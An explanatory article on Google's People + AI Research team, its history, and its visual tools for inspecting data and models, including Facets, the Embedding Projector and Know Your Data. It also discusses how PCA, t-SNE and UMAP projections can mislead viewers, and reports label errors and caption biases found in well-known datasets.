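# Google's People + AI Research initiative (PAIR) and its interactive tools for inspecting models

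## What PAIR is and the ideas its tools rest on

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a team at Google that studies how people build, understand and use artificial intelligence. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, specialists in data visualization, founded it in 2017 while working at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. The team publishes research, design guidance and teaching material, but it is best known for its free visual tools for inspecting models. A model here is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output. Users can look through the data behind a model, change an input to see how the prediction changes, or compare how often the model makes errors for different groups of people.

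### The 2017 announcement

Google announced the initiative on 10 July 2017 in the blog post *PAIR*. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) wrote that it would bring together researchers from across the company to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems. They divided the work by audience. For engineers and researchers, they asked which tools and teaching materials would make machine learning easier to build and understand. For domain experts, such as doctors, technicians, designers, farmers and musicians, they asked how AI could help with their work. For everyday users, they asked how to make the technology inclusive and whether designers might find uses for it that engineers had missed. They suggested that AI could be a material to design with, much as computer graphics had led to new kinds of interfaces as well as better pictures.

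The software they released that day, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, was for engineers only. Both programs let users look through the data from which a model learns. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new PAIR initiative focuses on the ‘human side’ of AI* (2017) noted that Google named no other tools at the launch. In *This Is How Google Wants to ‘Humanize’ Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2017) pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would help the professions on their list. Alongside their promise of inclusion, he reported a complaint from some academics, who suspected large companies of hoarding AI talent and keeping breakthroughs to themselves. Open-source releases address part of that complaint, since anyone can run and change the code, but they don't affect hiring.

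The tilt towards engineers continued with a later PAIR program for trying hypothetical inputs on a model, described in *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019). The team at first hoped that data journalists, activists and civil society groups would use it. After trials with users, they in practice restricted the audience to people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers, because using the tool required a trained model and a data set.

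### Roots in data visualization

The hope of reaching a wide public came from the founders' earlier work, which had little to do with AI. Viégas trained in design and Wattenberg in mathematics and computer science, and they began working together in 2003, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. At IBM they led the Visual Communication Lab, which built Many Eyes, a public website where anyone could upload a table of data, turn it into an interactive chart and discuss it with strangers. The site opened on 23 January 2007. In *Many Eyes* (2007), Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote that they wanted to see what happened when the audience grew, whereas visualization researchers usually worried about scaling up the data.

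That aim shaped the design. Many visitors arrived through a link from another site, with no training and little idea of what they were looking at, and would leave at once if a chart puzzled them. So the designers tried to provide what they called instant usability. They ruled out data formats that only programmers would understand, and gave every chart a fixed address so that people could link to it. IBM closed the site in 2015, though Wattenberg says on his own page, *Many Eyes*, that other visualization products still use its ideas.

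After IBM, Viégas and Wattenberg founded a visualization studio, Flowing Media, and then moved to Google. By July 2012 they were leading the data visualization group at Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Big Pictures with Big Messages* (Johnson, 2012), which reported on a talk they gave. Wattenberg said in the talk that data doesn't need to be simplified if its complexity is handled well. Their examples included their wind map, which draws the surface winds over the United States as moving trails. Viégas later recalled a meteorologist who had looked at such data every day for 25 years and said the map had helped him understand differences in wind patterns. This is only an anecdote, but PAIR's tools rest on the same hope that experts will notice something new in data they already have once it is drawn well.

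Machine learning entered this line of work through Google Brain's Big Picture group. The group's old web page, *Big Picture Group*, lists maps of YouTube trends and internet attacks alongside several machine learning tools, and has a notice that the group is now part of PAIR. One of the tools is TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that runs in a web browser. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result.

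In the Playground, the user chooses one of four artificial data sets, sets the number of layers and units, and presses a play button to start training. Each unit contains a tiny heatmap showing how it responds to every possible input (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*). A viewer can watch units in early layers form straight boundaries and units in later layers combine them into curved regions. These patterns are learned features, which the network develops in training without anyone specifying them in advance. The viewer can also see faults. When a network has more units than it needs, several may display nearly the same finished answer, and when the training speed is at its maximum, the network can fail to sort the data at all.

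Two of the Playground's design choices recur in PAIR's later tools. Users work by direct manipulation, moving a control and seeing the effect at once, without writing code, and they can undo any step. The browser's address also changes with every setting, so a teacher can send a class an exact experiment as a link. The designers cited Many Eyes for this feature. Smilkov and colleagues reported that onlookers laughed and even gasped as a network had trouble with a spiral of points. They did not measure whether using the Playground improved people's understanding of neural networks.

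PAIR therefore inherited a working group and a good part of its catalogue. People often count the Embedding Projector among PAIR's tools, but Smilkov and the Big Picture group released it on 7 December 2016, seven months before PAIR was announced (Smilkov, 2016, *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*).

### Guidebook, Explorables and other work

The team has since published much besides software for inspecting models, including the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), a manual for people who design products that use AI. It draws on academic research and the experience of more than a hundred Google employees and outside experts. Its six original chapters, each with a worksheet, follow the development of a product from start to finish. In May 2021, the team revised the chapters and added a set of design patterns.

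The AI Explorables are interactive essays for general readers, collected in Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained*. Their subjects include privacy, measures of fairness and how hiding a protected attribute such as race from a model can make its bias worse. A few introduce mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. An essay on salience maps, which shade each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output, is directly relevant to how useful visual inspection is. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, summarize the essay as showing that these maps can expose some biases in a data set, but that a subtle bias that appears only occasionally in the training data is hard to see.

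Dixon and Terry also credit PAIR with contributing to model cards, short standard documents about a model, and to a kit for writing similar documents about data sets. More recently the team has moved into social experiments. *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab* (Bhatia, 2026) describes the team's Deliberate Lab, a free platform where researchers can put people and AI agents into the same live discussion or negotiation and record what happens.

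### Who has run the team, and where it sits

Viégas and Wattenberg led PAIR until they became professors at Harvard, Wattenberg in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022. They planned to give up daily management but keep advising on strategy. The Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* also lists her as a Principal Scientist at Google, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg* lists him as a part-time member of PAIR. Meredith Ringel Morris, a researcher in human-computer interaction, was also Director of People + AI Research at one time, according to Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris*, which gives no dates. By May 2023, Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry were co-leading PAIR.

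PAIR has moved within Google more than once. An older biography, Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*, places it in Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. In May of that year, however, Dixon and Terry placed PAIR in Google Research, on the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Research would move to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people who build the models. He did not name PAIR, but his description fits the unit it had belonged to a year earlier. Wattenberg's Berkman Klein profile and Bhatia's interview of February 2026 both describe PAIR as part of Google DeepMind. It very probably moved with the other teams, though none of these sources gives a date.

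PAIR's current leadership is harder to establish. VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, a conference biography from 2024, still lists Terry as co-lead. Google Research's *Lucas Dixon* describes Dixon as a director of research at Google DeepMind who previously co-led PAIR, and names no successor. In August 2026, Google reorganized DeepMind. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left to start a company. Neither Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, nor SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) mentions PAIR, so it is unclear whether the reorganization affected the team.

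### The basic terms, in one example

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the What-If Tool on US census records. The model must predict from a person's record whether that person earns at least $50,000 a year. Each record is called an example, and each measured property that the model takes as input, such as age or weekly working hours, is called an input feature. The true answer is already known for every person in the file.

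The engineer splits the records into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which is held back to check how well the model does on people whose records were not used in training. Without that split, a model could get a perfect score by memorizing the answers.

A model that sorts examples into categories, here high and low income, is a classifier. Most classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and then compare it with a cut-off, the threshold. Suppose a very simple classifier uses only three input features (the numbers are invented):

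z = 0.05 × age + 0.3 × years of schooling + 0.04 × weekly hours − 7.3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula converts any value of z to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the four constants in the first formula until the scores fit the known answers as well as possible. For a person aged 40 with 13 years of schooling and a 45-hour week, z is 0.4 and the score is about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts a high income. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.7, the classifier predicts the opposite for the same person, even though the person's record and what the model has learned are unchanged.

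There are two ways to find out how working hours affect this prediction. Black-box probing uses only the model's inputs and outputs. If we change 45 hours to 30 and run the model again, the score drops to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. A white-box method uses the model's internals, such as its weights or its activations, which are the values its units compute on the way from input to output. Here the weight on hours is 0.04, so working 15 fewer hours lowers z by 0.6 for any person, whereas the probe gave a result for only one record. The white-box method is clearly better for a toy model like this, but a large neural network has millions of weights or more, and a single weight rarely has such a clear meaning.

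Most of PAIR's tools for inspecting models began as black-box tools, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues justified this approach by noting that people often can't access a model's internals and that black-box tools work with almost any kind of model. Displaying the internals would also have required users to write code for each model, which participants in their early trials tended not to want.

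A model multiplies its inputs by weights, so it needs a numerical form for entries such as the occupations in the census records. A neural network can learn an embedding for each occupation, which is a list of numbers that represents it, say (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) for nurse and (0.7, −0.1, 0.4) for midwife. Each list is a point in space, and if training has placed two points close together, the model will tend to treat those occupations alike. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov and Reif, 2016) uses "embedding" for the whole map from inputs to points. Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so people have to reduce them to two or three dimensions to view them.

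### Data as something to debug

In the launch post, Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine learning differs from ordinary software engineering in its "stronger need to debug not just code, but data too". Suppose that whoever compiled the income classifier's census file typed 0 whenever a person's working hours were unknown. The program would run without an error message, and an engineer could read every line of it and find nothing wrong. Yet training would fit the weight for working hours to thousands of people who seem to earn a salary without working. Reading the code doesn't reveal the problem because the model's rule came out of the data, and no programmer wrote it down to be checked. Vanian said that conventional debugging fails because the software constantly changes with the data it takes in, but this overstates the difficulty, since many models stay fixed once training ends.

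The founders gave no example in the post, but Wexler and colleagues later pointed to one involving test data. The US standards agency NIST had evaluated how well programs classify people's gender from their faces, using country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity. None of the ten places in its report was in Africa or the Caribbean. A program can score well on such an evaluation even if it does badly on the people left out. Counting the test records by country is enough to reveal the gap.

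## The Embedding Projector and the geometry of embeddings

The Embedding Projector is a web application for looking at how a model's embeddings are arranged. A model might represent the word "nurse" by 300 numbers, which together place it at a point in space. The arrangement of these points reflects what the model has learned. A single number, such as the 17th, usually means nothing by itself, so an engineer can't check embeddings column by column as they could census records, where each column has a meaning.

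Smilkov and Reif informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they worked, or wanted to work, with embeddings. Three tasks came up repeatedly. Many people wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours to decide whether to trust a model. Several wanted to see clusters and the overall shape of the data. Researchers also wanted to find meaningful directions, such as the kind of "female" direction that earlier work had found by subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman". Smilkov and Reif knew of no existing tool that helped with this last task.

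### Checking neighbours

When a user clicks on a point, the Projector lists the nearest points with their distances, measured in the original high-dimensional space rather than on the plot. Smilkov and Reif give the example of a music recommender, in which the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" should include "Whole Lotta Love" but not "Let It Go" from *Frozen*. If "Let It Go" is near the top of the list, something is wrong with the model or its data.

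A list of a point's nearest neighbours is good for catching an obvious mistake, but it is weak evidence for any explanation of why two points are close. In *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, a tutorial for Google's machine learning software TensorFlow, a small model learns to classify 25,000 film reviews and represents each word or word fragment by 16 numbers. "Hitchcock" ends up closer to "nightmare" and "Anderson" closer to "heart", which the tutorial attributes to Wes Anderson's heartwarming style. But the model had gone through the data only once, and the point for "Anderson" covers everyone with that surname in the reviews. A film fan could also have found an explanation if "Anderson" had ended up beside "nightmare".

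### Principal component analysis

To see clusters and overall shape, the user needs a picture in two or three dimensions. The Projector's simplest method for making one is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions, called components, are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The Projector computes the top ten components, and the user picks two or three as axes.

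The result is like a shadow in that points far apart in the picture are also far apart in the original data, but points that overlap may differ along a direction the picture leaves out. How much it leaves out depends on the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two components accounted for only 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. For a set of mouse brain cells, the first two accounted for 49.1%, and three major classes of cell stood out. Each component accounts for no more variance than the one before it, so the first ten could have accounted for at most a third of the variance in the Wikipedia data.

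### t-SNE and UMAP

The Projector's other general method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which keeps neighbours together at the expense of longer distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the formulas. For two points i and j at distance d_ij in the original space, the program computes

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

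where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that is large if j is one of i's close neighbours. The program chooses a separate σ_i for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get a single value P_ij for the pair.

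On the flat map, where the same two points lie at distance e_ij, their similarity is

Q_ij = (1 + e_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + e_kl²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of points. Starting from an initial layout, the program moves the points little by little to reduce the total mismatch, Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij). Two close neighbours have a large P_ij, so placing them far apart adds a lot to this total. Two distant points have a P_ij near zero and add almost nothing, whether the map puts them five centimetres apart or fifty. The map therefore has good information about neighbourhoods and very little about the distances between separate groups.

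Smilkov suggested using t-SNE to check that an embedding of handwritten digits puts images of the same digit together. The user can isolate the points in a cluster that looks interesting and rerun the projection on those alone. PAIR later included a similar embedding view in its Language Interpretability Tool.

The Projector now also offers UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a newer method related to t-SNE. De Bodt and colleagues explain both methods as physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes clusters tighter. *Understanding UMAP*, a PAIR explainer by Coenen and Pearce, describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and better at preserving overall structure. PCA may be the best of the three for overall structure, however. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets,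 t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and a method built to reproduce distances kept the overall layout best.

### Custom axes

With a custom axis, the user decides in advance what the picture should show. The user types two searches, and the program finds the points whose labels match each one. It averages each set of points to get its centroid and takes the difference between the centroids as a direction:

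v = centroid of set B − centroid of set A

position of a point x along the axis = (x · v) / |v|

Here x · v means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the products, and |v| is the length of v.

In an invented two-dimensional embedding of email phrases, "Thanks." lies at (0, 1) and "Will do." at (2, 1), so their centroid is (1, 1). "Thanks!" lies at (3, 6) and "Will do!" at (5, 4), so their centroid is (4, 5). The vector from the full-stop centroid to the exclamation-mark centroid is (3, 4), which has length 5. Projected onto this axis, the phrases with full stops fall at 0.8 and 2.0, and those with exclamation marks at 6.6 and 6.2. A new phrase at (2, 3) falls between the two groups, at 3.6. A phrase at (6, 0) also falls at 3.6, even though it is 5 units from the other new phrase, because the line between them is perpendicular to the axis.

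In this example, adding an exclamation mark shifts "Thanks" by (3, 5) and "Will do" by (3, 3), which is nearly the same step. Smilkov and Reif saw a similar pattern in real phrases from Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers to emails. They called the relationship between phrases ending in full stops and in exclamation marks "surprisingly regular", but gave no measurement. In his release post, Smilkov used an axis from "yeah" to "yes" to spread out the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." He hoped that directions such as formal versus casual would help people build more adaptable systems.

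Separation along a custom axis proves little by itself. If you draw twenty points at random from one bell-shaped cloud in 300 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and split them arbitrarily into two groups of ten, the groups will lie nearly 8 units apart along the axis between their centroids, and each will have a spread of only about 1 along it. The gap appears because the same points were used to define the axis. A fair test uses phrases that weren't used to define it. If new phrases with exclamation marks also land at the far end, the direction is probably real, although whether the model uses it in its computation is a question for mechanistic interpretability.

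### A shared representation across languages?

Google's translation researchers used the Projector to support a more ambitious claim, that a single network could represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. In 2016 Google Translate covered 103 languages, and building separate systems to translate between them took a great deal of computation, as Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) explained in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) instead trained one network on English–Japanese and English–Korean pairs, in both directions.

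Johnson, Schuster and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two, producing 444 translations. At each step of a translation, the network computes a context vector, a weighted sum of its internal values for the source sentence. The researchers loaded all 9,978 context vectors into the Projector, applied t-SNE in three dimensions and gave each of the 74 sentences its own colour. Clusters generally had a single colour. One cluster contained translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere from all three source languages. The researchers called such pictures "strong visual evidence" of a shared representation. In the abstract of the 2017 journal version, they wrote more cautiously that their analyses hint at a universal interlingua, a common internal language.

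The picture partly supports this. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together, so if the network had represented each language in its own region, the clusters would probably have followed language instead of meaning. But a t-SNE map can't show how much of the representation the languages share, and 74 sentences are a small sample.

Another picture in the same paper looked different. The researchers trained a network to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, then had it translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish, a pair absent from its training. Many of these direct translations formed a large region of their own. To find out whether the region was meaningful, the researchers measured, in the original 1,024 dimensions, how far the context vectors of each direct translation lay from those of the same sentence in a pair the network had trained on. Translations that lay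 farther away tended to be worse. The correlation between distance and quality was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality. This result is modest, but it is better evidence than either picture because it doesn't depend on the projection.

The quality scores also suggest that the languages partly shared a representation. Direct translation from Portuguese to Spanish scored 21.62 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while translation through English scored 30.91. From Spanish to Japanese, a larger network scored 9.14 directly and 18.00 through English. Direct translation couldn't have worked at all without some common representation, but that representation evidently worked less well for unrelated languages.

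### Common misreadings

Shortly before the Projector's release, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) published *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a guide to how t-SNE maps can be misread. They ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true shape they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adapts the neighborhood width σ_i around each point to the local density.

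"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" also found that distances between clusters were unreliable. One test used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. Another test used 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic but meaningless clumps. The paper recommends letting the layout settle and comparing several perplexities.

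Following that advice can't catch every error. Bergam and colleagues proved that data sets with strong and weak clusters can produce identical maps at every perplexity. This follows from the first formula above. If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, the top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance shrinks that difference to only 0.4%, but t-SNE draws the same map.

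Bergam and colleagues used real measurements of 2,638 cells to build an impostor dataset whose map was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so confusing the two datasets would not mislead a user who only wants to know which points are nearest. It could badly mislead someone judging how sharply a model separates two categories.

They also proved that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often appeared inside ordinary clusters. An engineer may therefore miss corrupted records by looking for them only at the edges of the map.

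### The dispute over exploratory use

The fiercest argument about these maps has been in biology, where researchers use them to display cells described by thousands of gene measurements. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. On average, fewer than 30% of the cells that appeared in either list appeared in both. Much of the loss occurred when PCA reduced the data to 50 dimensions, before t-SNE or UMAP was applied.

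They also wrote a program that fits data to any chosen outline, such as an elephant. By their measures, the elephant represented the data about as faithfully as t-SNE or UMAP did. They concluded that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive even for exploration, because a user has to work out the quirks of the method and the structure of the data at the same time. They recommended calculating specific quantities in the original space, then drawing the maps afterward as simplified illustrations.

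In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected that its measures tested only how well a map preserved distances. They added other measures, including how often a cell's neighbours on the map had the same cell type. This was more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA in two dimensions. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters, so the researchers repeated the test on simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusion.

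Lause and colleagues were right that the maps are much less arbitrary than an elephant-shaped one. But by their own figures, t-SNE and UMAP preserved less than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, which supports Chari and Pachter's point about exact neighbours. Both groups agree that maps distort distances and should not be used for further calculations, but they disagree about whether maps are a good source of ideas. It seems sensible for Projector users to take neighbours from the list and to check any clusters they see on the map in the original space.

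De Bodt, Kobak and colleagues take a similar view. They note that maps have revealed duplicated samples and incorrect labels, but advise users to test independently whatever they think they see. Analysts don't always follow such advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often used projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners frequently use the maps to study relationships between clusters, although the distances between clusters are often wrong.

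Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for most possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. Most possible patterns look random, and real data may be easier to show in few dimensions, but the result also covers data with clear clusters.

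### Newer checks and successor tools

Running a projection several times and trusting only what stays the same can still mislead. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. On one, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On another, a featureless cloud of random points, the runs produced almost identical dense and sparse patches that weren't in the data.

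They therefore suggest adding slight noise to the data before each run and plotting each point's median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns with little harm to the map's overall quality. Other researchers have tried to show or reduce these errors. The package in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* displays how a map distorts distances, and Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their paper, show that densMAP and UMATO preserve distances better than t-SNE and UMAP.

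The Projector's successors have mostly addressed scale and convenience. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from Apple that draws up to 4 million points smoothly and labels clusters automatically. In its demonstration, which maps 196,630 wine reviews, a user can filter by country, price or score and immediately see whether a cluster matches something already in the records. The Projector only partly supports this check. The tool still uses UMAP to draw its maps, so the same cautions apply. Ren and colleagues compared its features with those of other tools and measured how fast it draws, but left a user study for later.

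Such studies are rare for projections in general. The few that de Bodt and colleagues found suggest that people tend to treat the methods as black boxes, and that they prefer eye-catching maps, which often have well-separated classes.

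## Facets and faults in training data

Facets, the software that PAIR released at its launch, shows data before any model has learned from it, while the Embedding Projector shows how a model represents its data. The two parts of Facets are Overview, which summarizes each column of a data set, and Dive, which draws every record. PAIR later reused Facets components in the What-If Tool.

### Facets Overview

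Facets Overview takes one or more data sets, typically a training set and a test set, and displays a row of statistics for each input feature. For numeric features, these include the minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation. For text features, they include the number of different values, the most common value and the average length, according to the *facets-overview* documentation on PyPI. Each row also has a small chart, such as a histogram with ten bars of equal width. Suspicious figures, such as a high share of missing values, appear in bold red.

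A data set can have hundreds of features, so the user can sort them by signs of trouble. One option puts the features with the most missing or zero values first. Another sorts by how unevenly the values are spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of records with value i. A feature split evenly between two values has an entropy of 1 bit. If 95% of the records share one value, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. Neither sign proves that anything is wrong. Most people have no capital gains, for example, so a column for capital gains should consist mostly of zeros.

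When the user loads two data sets, Overview can also sort features by how much their distributions differ, using a chi-square test. The textbook statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the number of records with a given value in one of the sets, and E is the number that set would have if both sets had the same proportions. Here is an invented example with three columns of an income file:

| Column | Training set (1,000 people) | Test set (500 people) | χ² |
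|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 600 men, 400 women | 310 men, 190 women | 0.6 |
| Employer | 700 private, 200 government, 100 self-employed | 350 private, 50 government, 100 self-employed | 45 |
| Income label | 750 "low", 250 "high" | 375 "Low", 125 "High" | 1,500 |

Across both sets, 250 of the 1,500 people work for the government, so the test set should have about 83 of them. It has 50, which contributes (50 − 83.3)² / 83.3, or 13.3, to the total of 45. The raw counts partly hide this mismatch. Both sets have exactly 100 self-employed people, but that is 10% of the training set and 20% of the test set. Overview has a checkbox that switches its charts to percentages for this reason. The income label has the highest value possible for 1,500 people because the two sets have no label in common, so it would appear first if the features were sorted by distance.

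### Facets Dive

Dive draws each example as a dot, or as a thumbnail if it is an image. The user chooses one property to divide the examples into columns, another to divide them into rows and a third to colour them, and the examples glide to their new places. The launch post, *Facets* (Wexler, 2017), demonstrated this with all 16,281 people in a census test set, coloured by family relationship and divided by age and marital status.

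A model's predictions can serve as one of the properties. If the rows are the true labels and the columns are the predicted ones, the result is a confusion matrix, a standard table of which categories a model mixes up. Each cell normally contains a number, but in Dive it contains the images themselves, so the user can look at the cats that a model labeled as frogs.

### The faults Google reported

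The launch post has a real case of the label mismatch in the table above. In the public census files used in Google's demonstration, the income labels end in a full stop in the test set but not in the training set. A program that compares labels character by character would therefore mark even correct predictions as wrong. Wexler showed the fault at the top of Overview's list, sorted by distribution distance. Overview compares the two sets on every column, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while a one-line script would find the mismatch only if somebody thought to write it.

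Wexler and his colleagues used Dive to find one mislabeled image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They arranged the photographs as a confusion matrix and looked at those labeled as cats that a model had classified as frogs. One of them was a frog, which the model had classified correctly.

A script could also have found the "frog-cat", though it would have needed more than one line. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known data sets for label errors with a method called confident learning. For each image, they obtained label probabilities from a model that had not trained on that image. They used these to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that number of images, starting with those for which the model most strongly preferred another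 label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each of the 275 images flagged among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and they confirmed 54 errors. One of the errors in the paper is also a frog labelled as a cat, but it may be a different picture.

Both searches use disagreement between a model and a label to choose which images to check. The algorithm is better at covering a whole data set, but it couldn't replace the people, who kept the original label for the other 221 flagged images.

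Such errors can affect which model looks best. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images from ImageNet, a larger photo collection. Correcting these labels left the overall ranking of models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the models that scored highest against the original labels scored lowest against the corrected ones.

Google's other early example came from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which a neural network tries to guess what the player is drawing. In *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017), Google staff used Facets to arrange drawings of faces by country. They saw within seconds that the United States and Europe dominated, which made sense because the game was available only in English. More drawings came from Brazil and Thailand than the staff expected from non-English-speaking countries. Counting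 the drawings by country would have given the same result with exact figures.

Jana and Lovejoy also reported a fault found without Facets. With the artist Kyle McDonald, the team laid thousands of drawings on top of one another. Among more than 115,000 drawings of shoes, one sneaker-like style was so common that the network had learned to recognize only that style as a shoe. A simple count could not have revealed this because the data had no column for shoe style, so someone had to look at the drawings or have a program group them by appearance.

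All these examples come from Google's publicity for its tools and data. The posts don't include how long the searches took or what they missed. The project's home page, *Facets*, also lists "success stories" such as finding systematic errors, but without details.

### Know Your Data

PAIR released a successor, Know Your Data, in May 2021. It handled only images, and Product Hunt's *Know Your Data* lists 71 data sets available at launch. The tool offered labels from Google's image-recognition service alongside those already in a data set, so users could sort pictures by properties that nobody had recorded.

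Researchers on Google's Ethical AI team tried it on COCO Captions, a collection of more than 300,000 images, each with five captions written by people. Díaz and Denton (2021), in *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, asked whether the captions reflected gender and age biases. They used a table that compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

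expected count = (captions with word A × captions with word B) / all captions

ratio = actual count / expected count

Suppose "attractive" appears in 300 of 10,000 captions and a male word in 2,000. By chance, about 60 captions would contain both. If only 12 do, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.2. The totals are invented, but the researchers reported 12 and about 60 for "attractive" and the group "male/man/boy". With "female/woman/girl", "attractive" appeared 2.62 times as often as chance would predict. The logarithm of the ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and the tool used a normalized version of it.

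To find activities, the researchers filtered for words containing "-ing". Shopping and cooking were associated more with women than with men, while skateboarding, surfing and snowboarding were associated more with men. These patterns might come from the choice of photographs, but the word "attractive" reflected the caption writers' own judgement. Díaz and Denton therefore pointed out that adding pictures of under-represented groups would not be enough, and suggested better guidelines for caption writers.

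Words for old age rarely appeared with verbs of movement. The counts alone could have misled the researchers, since "old" often describes objects. When they opened the images behind "old" and "running", they found several locomotives and no older people. A script could have calculated every ratio in the study, but the researchers could easily catch this kind of mistake by clicking on a number to see its images.

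The researchers still had to decide which words to compare, and their case study covered gender and age but not skin colour. A separate analysis of COCO, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, found that captions used different words for lighter- and darker-skinned people even after controlling for the images' appearance.

The record for PAIR's *Know Your Data* (2021) lists the code as archived, with the last change in October 2022.

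### Limits of scale

According to PAIR's *Facets* documentation, Dive can handle up to tens of thousands of items. That is enough for CIFAR-10's test images, but Google released 50 million Quick, Draw! drawings, so a view of 50,000 would show one in a thousand. When Northcutt and colleagues applied their algorithm to the whole collection, it flagged 6.8 million drawings as possibly mislabeled. They had people check 2,500 of these and estimated from the results that about 5.1 million drawings, or 10% of the collection, had the wrong label.

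The number of possible views is also a problem. The census file has only 15 columns, but a user can pair them in 105 ways before choosing a colour, and Dive does not indicate which pairs are worth examining.

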